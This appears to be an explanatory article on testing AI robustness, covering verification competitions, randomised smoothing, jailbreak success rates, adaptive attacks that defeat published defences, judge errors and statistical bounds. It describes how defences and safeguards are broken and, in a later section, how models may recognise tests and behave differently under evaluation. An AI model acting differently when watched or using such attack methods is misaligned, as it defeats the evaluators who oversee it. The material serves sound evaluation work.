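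These ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1. Verifiers can reduce this problem by tracking how each unit depends on the input, and by cutting the input range into pieces and examining each one separately. If the range is cut in half, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 0.5 for each half. Repeated cutting can settle many hard cases, but the number of pieces may grow until time runs out. A verifier therefore returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

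An annual competition tracks the progress of such tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the main track contained 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had the year before. In 2025 it settled 2,575 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

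The problems show the scale at which proofs are practical. One long-standing set uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, so a verifier can cover large ranges of the situations an aircraft might meet. Another set uses vision transformers, which share their general design with language models. They have at most 76,000 parameters, classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and are tested with a bound of 1/255, an eighth of RobustBench's. The largest network in the image problems has 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to check involve changing only a single pixel.

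The competition has no problems about whole chat assistants, whose language models may have billions of parameters. The closest is a set of 1,080 problems about small networks that classify sentences, for example to detect when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and use the verifier to try to prove that every point in the box gets the same classification. Such a proof doesn't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box, and it doesn't show whether the larger model assigns sensible numbers.

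Users of a proof also have to trust the program that produced it. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, and its developers built it over two months, mostly by instructing an AI coding assistant. The organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network. They can't check a proof this way, so it stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. They therefore include some problems with hidden counterexamples, and any tool that reports a proof for one of these must have a bug. Kaulen and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that another program can check.

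Rounding is another difficulty, because proofs usually assume exact numbers and computers use approximations. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide a robustness guarantee for almost any classifier, but not with complete certainty. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the following procedure for an image.

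1. Choose a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy of the image, add to every colour value a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Colour values here run from 0 to 1.
2. Make a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and see which category the classifier picks most often.
3. Make a much larger number of fresh copies, such as 100,000, and count how often it picks that category.
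4. From the count, calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that the classifier picks the category when it sees a noisy copy.
5. If p is above one half, answer with that category and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise give no answer.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, 99% of values lie below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. If the classifier is less steady, p is lower and R falls, to 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0.13 at p = 0.6.

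The formula works because an attacker who moves the image by a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that, for any classifier, the probability of the top category then can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.5 equals one standard deviation of the noise, so the top category keeps a probability of at least Φ(1.33), or about 91%, and remains the most probable. Its probability could fall to one half only at a distance of 1.16.

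*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula that also uses the runner-up, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ is the lower bound for the top category and p₂ is an upper bound for the runner-up. If the runner-up might hold all of the remaining 1%, Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −2.33 and the radius is again 1.16. If those votes are spread over many categories, the radius can be larger.

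The radius is an ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker limited to 1.16 could move one colour value from 0 to 1, or move all 3,072 of them by about 0.021, which is roughly 5 on the scale of 0 to 255. The RobustBench bound lets an attacker move every value by 8 on that scale, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. A certificate of 1.16 therefore doesn't cover every change AutoAttack is allowed to make on RobustBench, and a buyer can't compare the two results without this conversion.

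Researchers summarise results for a whole test set by reporting certified accuracy at a given radius, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least that size. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

This guarantee applies to the procedure that adds noise and takes a vote, not to the original classifier, so whoever deploys the system has to run that procedure on every input, which takes extra computation. There is also a small chance, which the tester sets in advance, that an unlucky sample made p too high. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every image the same category with a probability of 0.75. All of its answers would be certified, but the classifier would be useless.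 They also point out that an image can be certified after an attacker has already altered it, in which case the guarantee applies to the wrong answer.

### Fog, blur and foreign road signs

To test robustness to natural change, the tester collects or simulates the changes that are likely to occur and measures accuracy on them.

A corruption suite applies a fixed set of simulated changes to an existing test set. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best known, ImageNet-C. It has 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each type by the error of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. They then average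 the results over the 15 types, and a lower score is better. If AlexNet gets 80% of foggy images wrong and a new classifier gets 60% wrong, the new classifier's score for fog is 75%.

The average is convenient for ranking classifiers, but a carmaker would want the separate figures, because a classifier that handles compressed images well may still perform badly in fog. The blur test on the emotion recogniser in the Fraunhofer trial was a small test of this kind.

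A test on shifted data uses real inputs from a different time, place or source, rather than simulated effects such as fog. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) kept the shift as small as they could by following ImageNet's original collection procedure to build a new test set. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points.

Larger shifts can change which system looks best. Kaulen and colleagues include results for two small networks that Eraşcu and Postovan trained to recognise German road signs and tested on signs from other countries.

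| Test images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| German signs | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| Belgian signs | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| Chinese signs | 81.5% | 83.9% |

Network A does better in Germany and Belgium, and network B does better in China. The rows aren't quite comparable, because the researchers kept only the types of sign that also exist in Germany, which left 15 of the 58 Chinese types. Within each row, however, both networks were tested on the same task. Both date from 2023, and a larger modern network would probably do better in all three countries.

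A few researchers have tried to prove robustness to natural change. One set of problems in the verification competition involves checking whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when a robot's camera moves slightly. The movements are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre, far smaller than the vibration of a real robot.

### Attacking a chat assistant

Attackers of a language model write whole messages, so an assessor can't limit them to changes of 8/255. People may also disagree about whether a reply counts as a failure. The assessor therefore has to specify a list of goals, a way of generating attacks, a rule for scoring the replies and a limit on effort.

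The cheapest way to generate attacks is to reuse a fixed set of prompts. The tester sends the same messages to every model and counts the bad replies, so the test is easy to repeat. Automated red teaming starts from a fixed list of goals instead, and a program writes the messages. The program is often a language model that reads each reply and revises its next attempt. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) compared 18 such methods on 33 models and defences, using a list of 510 harmful behaviours. Human red teamers are slower and more expensive, but they can notice something odd in a reply and follow it up.

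Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so testers commonly give them to another language model, the judge, with instructions on what counts as a success. The judge makes mistakes, so careful testers compare a sample of its verdicts with those of people. The bank from earlier can largely avoid these mistakes by filling its test accounts with invented customers, giving each a unique code, and searching the replies for the codes. If the assistant can also take actions, such as making a payment, the tester can check the records to see whether it did.

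Testers usually summarize robustness as an attack success rate, commonly calculated per attempt or per goal. Suppose the bank's testers invent 20 customers and make 50 attempts to obtain each one's data, so that each customer is one goal. If 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed and expose 12 customers, the success rate is 3% per attempt and 60% per goal. The bank's claim sets a limit of 1 successful attempt in 1,000, so the assistant has failed badly. Someone whose data is in the system may care more about the per-goal rate.

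*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast from a large public competition. Participants attacked 22 AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions, in 44 realistic settings. They made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden financial transactions. Just over 60,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. But when the researchers collected the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

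The two findings are consistent. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and copy what works, which would usually improve their chances. The researchers also found that larger and more capable models were not much more robust than others.

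### Hours instead of percentages

Success rates become less informative when a system resists nearly everything the testers try in the time available. Testers can then measure how much work is needed to break the system. Makers of safes have long done this. The American TL-30 rating, for example, means that a safe resisted expert attack with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured safeguards against misuse by how long its experts take to break them. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes in the earlier model and more than seven hours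 in the later one, roughly a fortyfold increase. The experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, so a count of systems broken would have shown no improvement.

If no attacker succeeds, the effort they spent is only a lower bound on the effort needed to break the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports such a test of a system from the AI company Anthropic, in which separate models screen the language model's inputs and outputs. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But this version also refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical one and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated attacks. Screening reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The hours and the percentages therefore describe different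 versions. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels of the challenge within about a week, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

The number of hours an attack takes also depends on the attacker. An expert with good tools may do in ten minutes what takes a beginner a month, and once somebody publishes an attack, the next person can repeat it in almost no time. A figure in expert hours therefore needs to come with a description of the experts, what they knew about the system, what software they used and what counted as success. With those details, a bank can at least consider whether a thief would find seven hours of skilled work worthwhile.

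### What a test can settle

The best reason to measure robustness is that a measurement can prove a confident person wrong. The developers whose defences Croce and Hein broke were specialists, and many had published at leading conferences after peer review. Detailed guidance on how to test a defence was available by 2019, but Croce and Hein found that even some papers that tried to follow it had overestimated the robustness of their defences. Discovering these errors required running stronger attacks.

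The amount of evidence needed to refute a robustness claim depends on the claim. If a bank says that its assistant never reveals another customer's data, one confirmed leak refutes it, however unusual the tester or unlikely the attack. Refuting a claim about how often the assistant leaks data takes enough attempts to show that the failures are unlikely to be due to chance. Either way, the tester can give the bank the successful attack to run again, which makes the finding harder to dispute than most in an audit.

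Measurements also allow comparisons that documents can't support. Suppose the bank's supplier offers a new version of its language model and says in the release notes that it is more secure. The bank can run the same attacks against the old and new versions in otherwise identical systems. If the old version leaks in 4 attempts out of 10,000 and the new one in 31, the bank has good reason to refuse the update, even if nobody can explain the difference. The comparison is useful even if stronger attacks exist, provided that the developers didn't prepare either version for these particular attacks.

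Finally, a test can reveal faults that its designers weren't looking for. A tool called Agate finished last of the thirteen entrants in the 2026 verification competition. Its developer traced part of the poor result to a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples Agate reported, and has since fixed the bug and added tests to catch similar errors. He didn't know about the bug when he submitted the program, so the tool's description couldn't have mentioned it.

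## Why can a good robustness score mislead?

The bug in Agate made a program look worse than it was. Mistakes in robustness tests more often make a system look better, because a buggy attack tends to fail, and the tester counts that failure in the defence's favour. Carlini and colleagues warn that such mistakes are very hard to catch. Developers who have worked hard on a defence must then try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work.

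### Hiding the gradient

A defence can defeat projected gradient descent by making the gradient useless, without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees the image. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96. Such small changes don't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and the search never leaves its starting point. But raising the value from 100 to 105 changes the rounded value to 112, and a change of 5 is within the usual bound of 8. An attacker who finds the right set of such changes can still make the classifier give a wrong answer.

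Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this effect in nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Their developers had argued that all nine defences withstood white-box attackers. Seven hid the gradient using one of three methods, and the researchers found a way round each method.

Rounding and similar operations leave the attacker without a usable gradient. To get around this, the attacker rounds the image as normal but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. This works because the rounded image is much like the original, and the small errors matter little over the many steps of an attack.

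Other defences change each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. The attacker averages the gradients from many runs against these defences.

A defence may also clean up the image by repeating a calculation many times, and the gradient can shrink at each step. If it halves 50 times, less than a trillionth of it is left. The attacker can get around this by restricting the search to images that the clean-up would leave unchanged, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the clean-up.

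These techniques defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Models using any of the six on its own classified at most 9% of images correctly under attack. One of the two defences that did not hide the gradient was adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about the usual bound. The researchers' results were consistent with its developers' claims.

Testers can check for a hidden gradient without inventing a new attack. An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single large step. An attacker who can compute gradients should do better than one who sees only the model's answers. Trying 100,000 random changes should not turn up adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. Raising the bound on the size of the change should raise the success rate, and with no bound the attack should always succeed, since the attacker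 can replace a picture of a cat with one of a ship. If any of these checks fails, the search is probably not working. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not catch every case.

### Attacks built for one defence

The remedy for weak attacks is an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences whose developers tried this rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, although nearly all the developers had run adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

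A defence called k-winners-take-all was designed to hide the gradient. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested, each layer keeps the largest tenth of its outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly. The developers combined this defence with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy against attacks of 20 to 40 steps.

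Tramèr and colleagues first tried a 400-step attack, which found adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the loss around an image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient at any point reflected only the flat stretch around it, not the next jump. So at each step they averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps of this new attack, the classifier's accuracy was 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives much higher accuracy under attack, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

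Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas rather than a random sample, so this result doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But they reported on every defence they chose. All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply. The successful attacks used only well-known tools, so a lack of technology can't explain the original results.

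The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

Adversarial training remains one of the few effective defences for image classifiers. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it is hard to scale to large models, does not carry over from one threat model to another, and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The paper concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

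### One attempt or a thousand

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied relied on random sampling. When they repeatedly submitted the same unaltered test image, it gave a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore cause an error just by resubmitting the image. At a 5% error rate, 60 submissions would produce at least one error with a probability of about 95%.

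If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The bank's limit of 1 in 1,000 means p = 0.1%. At exactly that rate, an outsider who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting another customer's data. The chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, over 1,000 attempts and to more than 99% over 5,000. The bank can therefore meet its claim and still lose data to an attacker who keeps trying. Attackers who learn from refusals may do better, but someone who repeats a message the assistant always refuses will never succeed.

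In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. One study compared two jailbreak methods on the same model. The researchers' own method varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, and an older method added a specially constructed string of text to each request. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. But the researchers collected 392 replies to each request for the new method and scored the most promising one, while they collected only one for the older method. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old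 one.

In a repeat of part of the experiment, the success rate with one reply per request stayed near 20% except at the settings that made the model's wording most random. With the best of 49 replies, the rate rose as the wording became more random.

Two assistants with the same single-attempt rate can have very different rates after repeated attempts. Imaginary assistants A and B each comply with 1% of single attempts across 100 forbidden requests, so a buyer who sees only that rate can't tell them apart. Assistant A has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request. Assistant B always complies with one particular request and never with the other 99. After 392 attempts at every request, A will have complied with about 98 of the requests and B with only one.

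Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies was judged a successful attack. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge. Much of that method's success may therefore have come from trying many times. Similarly, a supplier that reports the success rate for single attempts can look far safer than one that reports how often at least one of 50 attempts succeeds, even if they sell the same model.

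### Wrong verdicts and wrong questions

A success rate also depends on how accurately the judge scores the replies. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems. The judge scores 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet its verdicts give success rates of 46% and 60%.

Two equally robust systems can get different scores because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. Suppose 50 out of 100 attacks succeed on each system. On the first, the judge recognises 38 of the successes and wrongly adds 8 of the failures, so it reports 46 successes. On the second, it recognises 45 and wrongly adds 15, so it reports 60. Other researchers found that judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's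 accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

For the bank, a missed leak is a more serious error than a false alarm. Its assistant should leak rarely, so a person can check every reply that the judge flags and discard the false alarms. Nobody reads the thousands of unflagged replies, so missed leaks go unnoticed. If the judge misses half of all leaks, an assistant that appears to leak in 1 attempt out of 1,000 leaks in 1 out of 500. Searching for the invented customers' codes also misses some leaks, such as a code that the assistant spells backwards.

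When leaks are rare, a judge may agree closely with human readers without being able to detect leaks. If 2% of replies contain a leak, a judge that never reports one will agree with accurate readers 98% of the time. Some statistical measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, and this judge scores zero on them. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers that evaluate AI agents and found that 26 reported no such measure, so readers can't tell whether the judges in those 26 papers were accurate.

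The test questions can also make a score misleading. Many of the 160 requests in the Llama 2 experiment were not clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten concerned political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. The 83% figure is therefore some evidence of what persistence can achieve, but little evidence of danger. On a test like this, a supplier can also improve its score by making the model refuse harmless requests more often.

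Sometimes a model scores well because it was trained on the test questions. Developers train models on known attacks, and a public test set is a convenient source of them. A model trained this way may refuse a test question as worded but comply with a paraphrase. Carlini and colleagues warn of the same problem with image classifiers, where training against one attack can produce a defence that works only against that attack. Testers can keep some questions private and reword the public ones to see whether the score falls.

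### When the tested system behaves differently in use

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured failure rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so the rate can change while the model stays the same. A good score can also mislead if the bank's testers run the assistant at its least random setting and the developers later choose a more random one, because persistent attackers may then succeed much more often than the test suggested.

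Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make sure that results apply outside a test's specific settings. One reason is that a model may recognise the test.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to cheat, but a language model might behave differently under test without anybody intending it, if it has learned in training what tests look like and which answers score well.

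Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that models recognise their situation so well that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Mallen, more reassuringly, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Even without such a goal, a model could still refuse more often during a test because the message looked like a test question.

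Running more tests doesn't necessarily make a good score more trustworthy. Suppose a model recognises the test at the start and adopts a cautious way of answering throughout. Ten thousand safe replies would then mostly show that the model is cautious during tests. Kaur argues that all the results depend on the single choice to answer cautiously, so together they can reveal no more about the model than that choice does.

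The bank's precautions might reveal to the assistant that it is being tested, since real customers don't have strange codes in their records. The testers could make the invented customers more realistic, base their messages on real conversations, and compare the assistant's replies with and without obvious signs of a test. A large difference would show that the test score is unreliable. If there is no difference, the assistant may still have recognised both versions as tests.

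### Guarantees that cover too little

A mathematical certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every change within its bound. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate can still give a false sense of security.

Researchers who report certified accuracy know the correct category of every test image, so they can count only the correct answers. Once the system is in use, nobody has that information, so a user can't tell a certified right answer from a certified wrong one. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal for a user is the absence of a certificate.

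The guarantee also depends on which measure of distance is used to limit the attacker's changes. If an attacker can change every colour value in an image, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees protection only up to a change of r/√d to each, where d is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 1.16, this limit was about 5 on the scale of 0 to 255. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values, the same radius covers a change of only about 0.8 to each. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a change of 2 or 3 to every value, which nobody would notice. It probably doesn't cover a slight rotation either, because that can change many values.

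Certificates may even help attackers by showing them where they don't need to look for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

Cullen and colleagues accept that some guaranteed protection is better than none, but they think people will probably misread the word "guarantee" and neglect other precautions. They base this prediction on argument, not observations of users, and call for research on how people understand such claims. Their criticism is strongest where a supplier advertises a system as certified without stating the radius, the type of change and the share of inputs that received a certificate. A careful engineer who knows all three can still use the certificate as one protection among several.

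### Checklists for the test itself

Testers have responded to these problems partly with checklists. The best known for adversarial examples is by Carlini and colleagues, and its first item is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly.

The most important checklist items are those that can invalidate a result if testers skip them. Testers should state the threat model, attack the complete defence with adaptive attacks, and describe each attack with all its settings. They should release the code and the trained model, and report accuracy with and without an attack. They should also plot the attack's success rate against the size of the permitted change, up to the size at which the attack always succeeds.

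Further items deal with common mistakes. Testers should use attacks that differ substantially from one another, including at least one that needs no gradient. They should also check that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise an attack's success rate, because if it does, the search stopped too early. In some cases Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes to each image, or checking that a new attack works on defences that others have already broken. They included each item because they knew of several faulty evaluations whose flaws it would have exposed.

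They also call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could probably pass them all, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences then known, did not pass every item.

In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which proposes a defence, the researchers filled in the list for their own work. Beside the item on accuracy without an attack, they wrote "We reported." For the threat model, they wrote that their system has no attack detector and does not hide gradients, but they didn't say what the attacker wants, knows or can do. For adaptive attacks, they named two standard methods and one designed for their system. That answer is better than many, but readers can't tell from it how hard the researchers tried to make the third attack work.

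Tests of AI agents need different checks, because an agent acts in a simulated environment and a program has to determine whether it succeeded. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for these tests in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Some items concern the tasks, such as clearing away everything left over from the previous task, keeping the agent from seeing the correct answers, and freezing the environment so that others can repeat the test. Other items concern the scoring. If a language model acts as judge, testers should show how accurate and consistent it is and how well it agrees with people, and design it to resist manipulation.

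Zhu and colleagues applied their list to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. One benchmark, which simulates airline customer service, included impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. It counted an empty reply to these as a success, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent based on the language model GPT-4o.

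These benchmarks measure what agents can do rather than how well they withstand attack, so the list does not replace Carlini and colleagues' advice on attacks. But the airline example applies directly to the bank. An assistant that never replies would pass the bank's leak test perfectly because it would leak nothing. The bank also needs to measure how many ordinary questions the assistant answers correctly, just as Carlini and colleagues ask for a model's accuracy when it is not under attack.

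A checklist can also prompt researchers to disclose weaknesses. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on research problems, goes through Zhu and colleagues' checklist and reports that the study's main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers. Several evaluation organisations have adopted the AEF-1 standard, which includes questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR found that the nonprofit SecureBio disclosed under this standard that it had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model. According to the standard, independent evaluations often need at least 20.

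### What still depends on the attacker's skill

A reader with Carlini and colleagues' checklist could have spotted problems in how k-winners-take-all was tested. The developers had used few attack steps, had not tried to estimate the gradient from the classifier's outputs, and had not plotted accuracy against the size of the change to the input. The reader might not have known how to break the defence, but would have had good reason to doubt the 50% figure.

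Another of the thirteen defences was much harder to fault. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted more than usual, because known adversarial examples tend to be sensitive to noise. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks, and they had tested it against an attack that took the noise into account. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the paper, although it gave few results beyond the detection rates.

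Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by working out why the known attacks were easy to detect. Projected gradient descent makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong answer. Attacks that minimise the change to an image stop just past the point where the answer flips, so noise easily flips it back. The researchers altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. After they also allowed for the noise, every image fooled the classifier and the defence detected none of them.

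The checklist already included the general advice to use an adaptive attack, but not the idea of copying an ordinary picture's scores. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Automated attacks and checklists can evidently still expose many poor evaluations with little effort. AutoAttack, for example, lowered the reported accuracy of 48 out of 49 classifiers without any adjustment. But if these methods find no weakness, that does not show that a skilled person would also have failed to find one.

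Testers can at least gather evidence of their own skill, and Kaur's analysis shows that this evidence should cover how often they break strong systems as well as weak ones. A team that breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones is nine times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one. A team that breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones may seem more skilled, but it is only one and a half times as likely to fail against a strong system, so its failure to break a new system is weaker evidence that the system is strong. These figures are illustrative, and few testers know their own rates.

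The bank could roughly check its testers' ability by having them also attack a second assistant in which the developers have deliberately planted a leak, without telling the testers which assistant is which. If they miss the planted leak, their failure to break the real assistant is weak evidence that it is secure. If they find it, this shows that they can find leaks of that kind.

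## How much can a limited number of tests prove?

Suppose the bank's testers find the planted leak and then attack the real assistant 520 times without obtaining anyone's data. No number of failed attempts can prove that the assistant never leaks, although one success would have disproved it. The failed attempts do limit how often it can plausibly leak, and that limit depends on the number of attempts.

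### From a clean run to a bound

If n independent attempts each have probability p of succeeding, the earlier formula gives a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ that all of them fail. An assistant that leaks in 1% of attempts has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 attempts without a leak, so a clean run is strong evidence against a leak rate that high. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance of a clean run is 59%, so a clean run does little to rule that rate out.

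Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 520 clean attempts the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Supporting the bank's claim of at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean attempts.

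Testers report a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 as an upper bound with 95% confidence. This means that an assistant that leaks more often than that has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular assistant meets the claim isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

Even a good assistant can fail this test. One that leaks in 1 out of 2,000 attempts easily satisfies the bank's claim, yet it has a 78% chance of leaking at least once in 2,995 attempts. To have a 90% chance of passing, an assistant must leak no more than about once in 28,000 attempts. The bank can instead plan a longer test of about 4,740 attempts, where at most one leak would support the same claim with the same confidence.

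The team has to choose its test plan before it starts. Suppose it runs the shorter test, patches the assistant after a leak, and begins again. If the patches achieve nothing and the true leak rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, each run has a 5% chance of finding no leaks, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten runs will find none.

### Attempts that count for less than one

The formula assumes independent attempts, but testers often write theirs in families, rewording one idea many times. If the assistant resists one member of a family, it will probably resist the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ measures how closely its results agree. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The bank's 2,995 attempts would then count as about 880 independent ones,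 and the bound would rise to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the families where the exact figure matters.

Published results don't always allow such a correction. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2. In the document published with the model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that draw a harmful response within five tries (0.33% to 3.09%, with 95% confidence), but not the share of responses that are harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

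The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs that the testers drew from. If they wrote every message in English, the bound from 2,995 clean attempts doesn't cover messages in Polish. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that prompts within the sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Since most of those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show whether the sets resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

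An attacker who chooses inputs breaks both assumptions. Suppose one message in a million always gets the system to reveal another customer's data. Testers who draw messages at random will almost certainly miss it, and their bound of 1 in 1,000 will still be correct for the average failure rate over all messages. But an attacker who finds that message will succeed every time they send it. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not independent.

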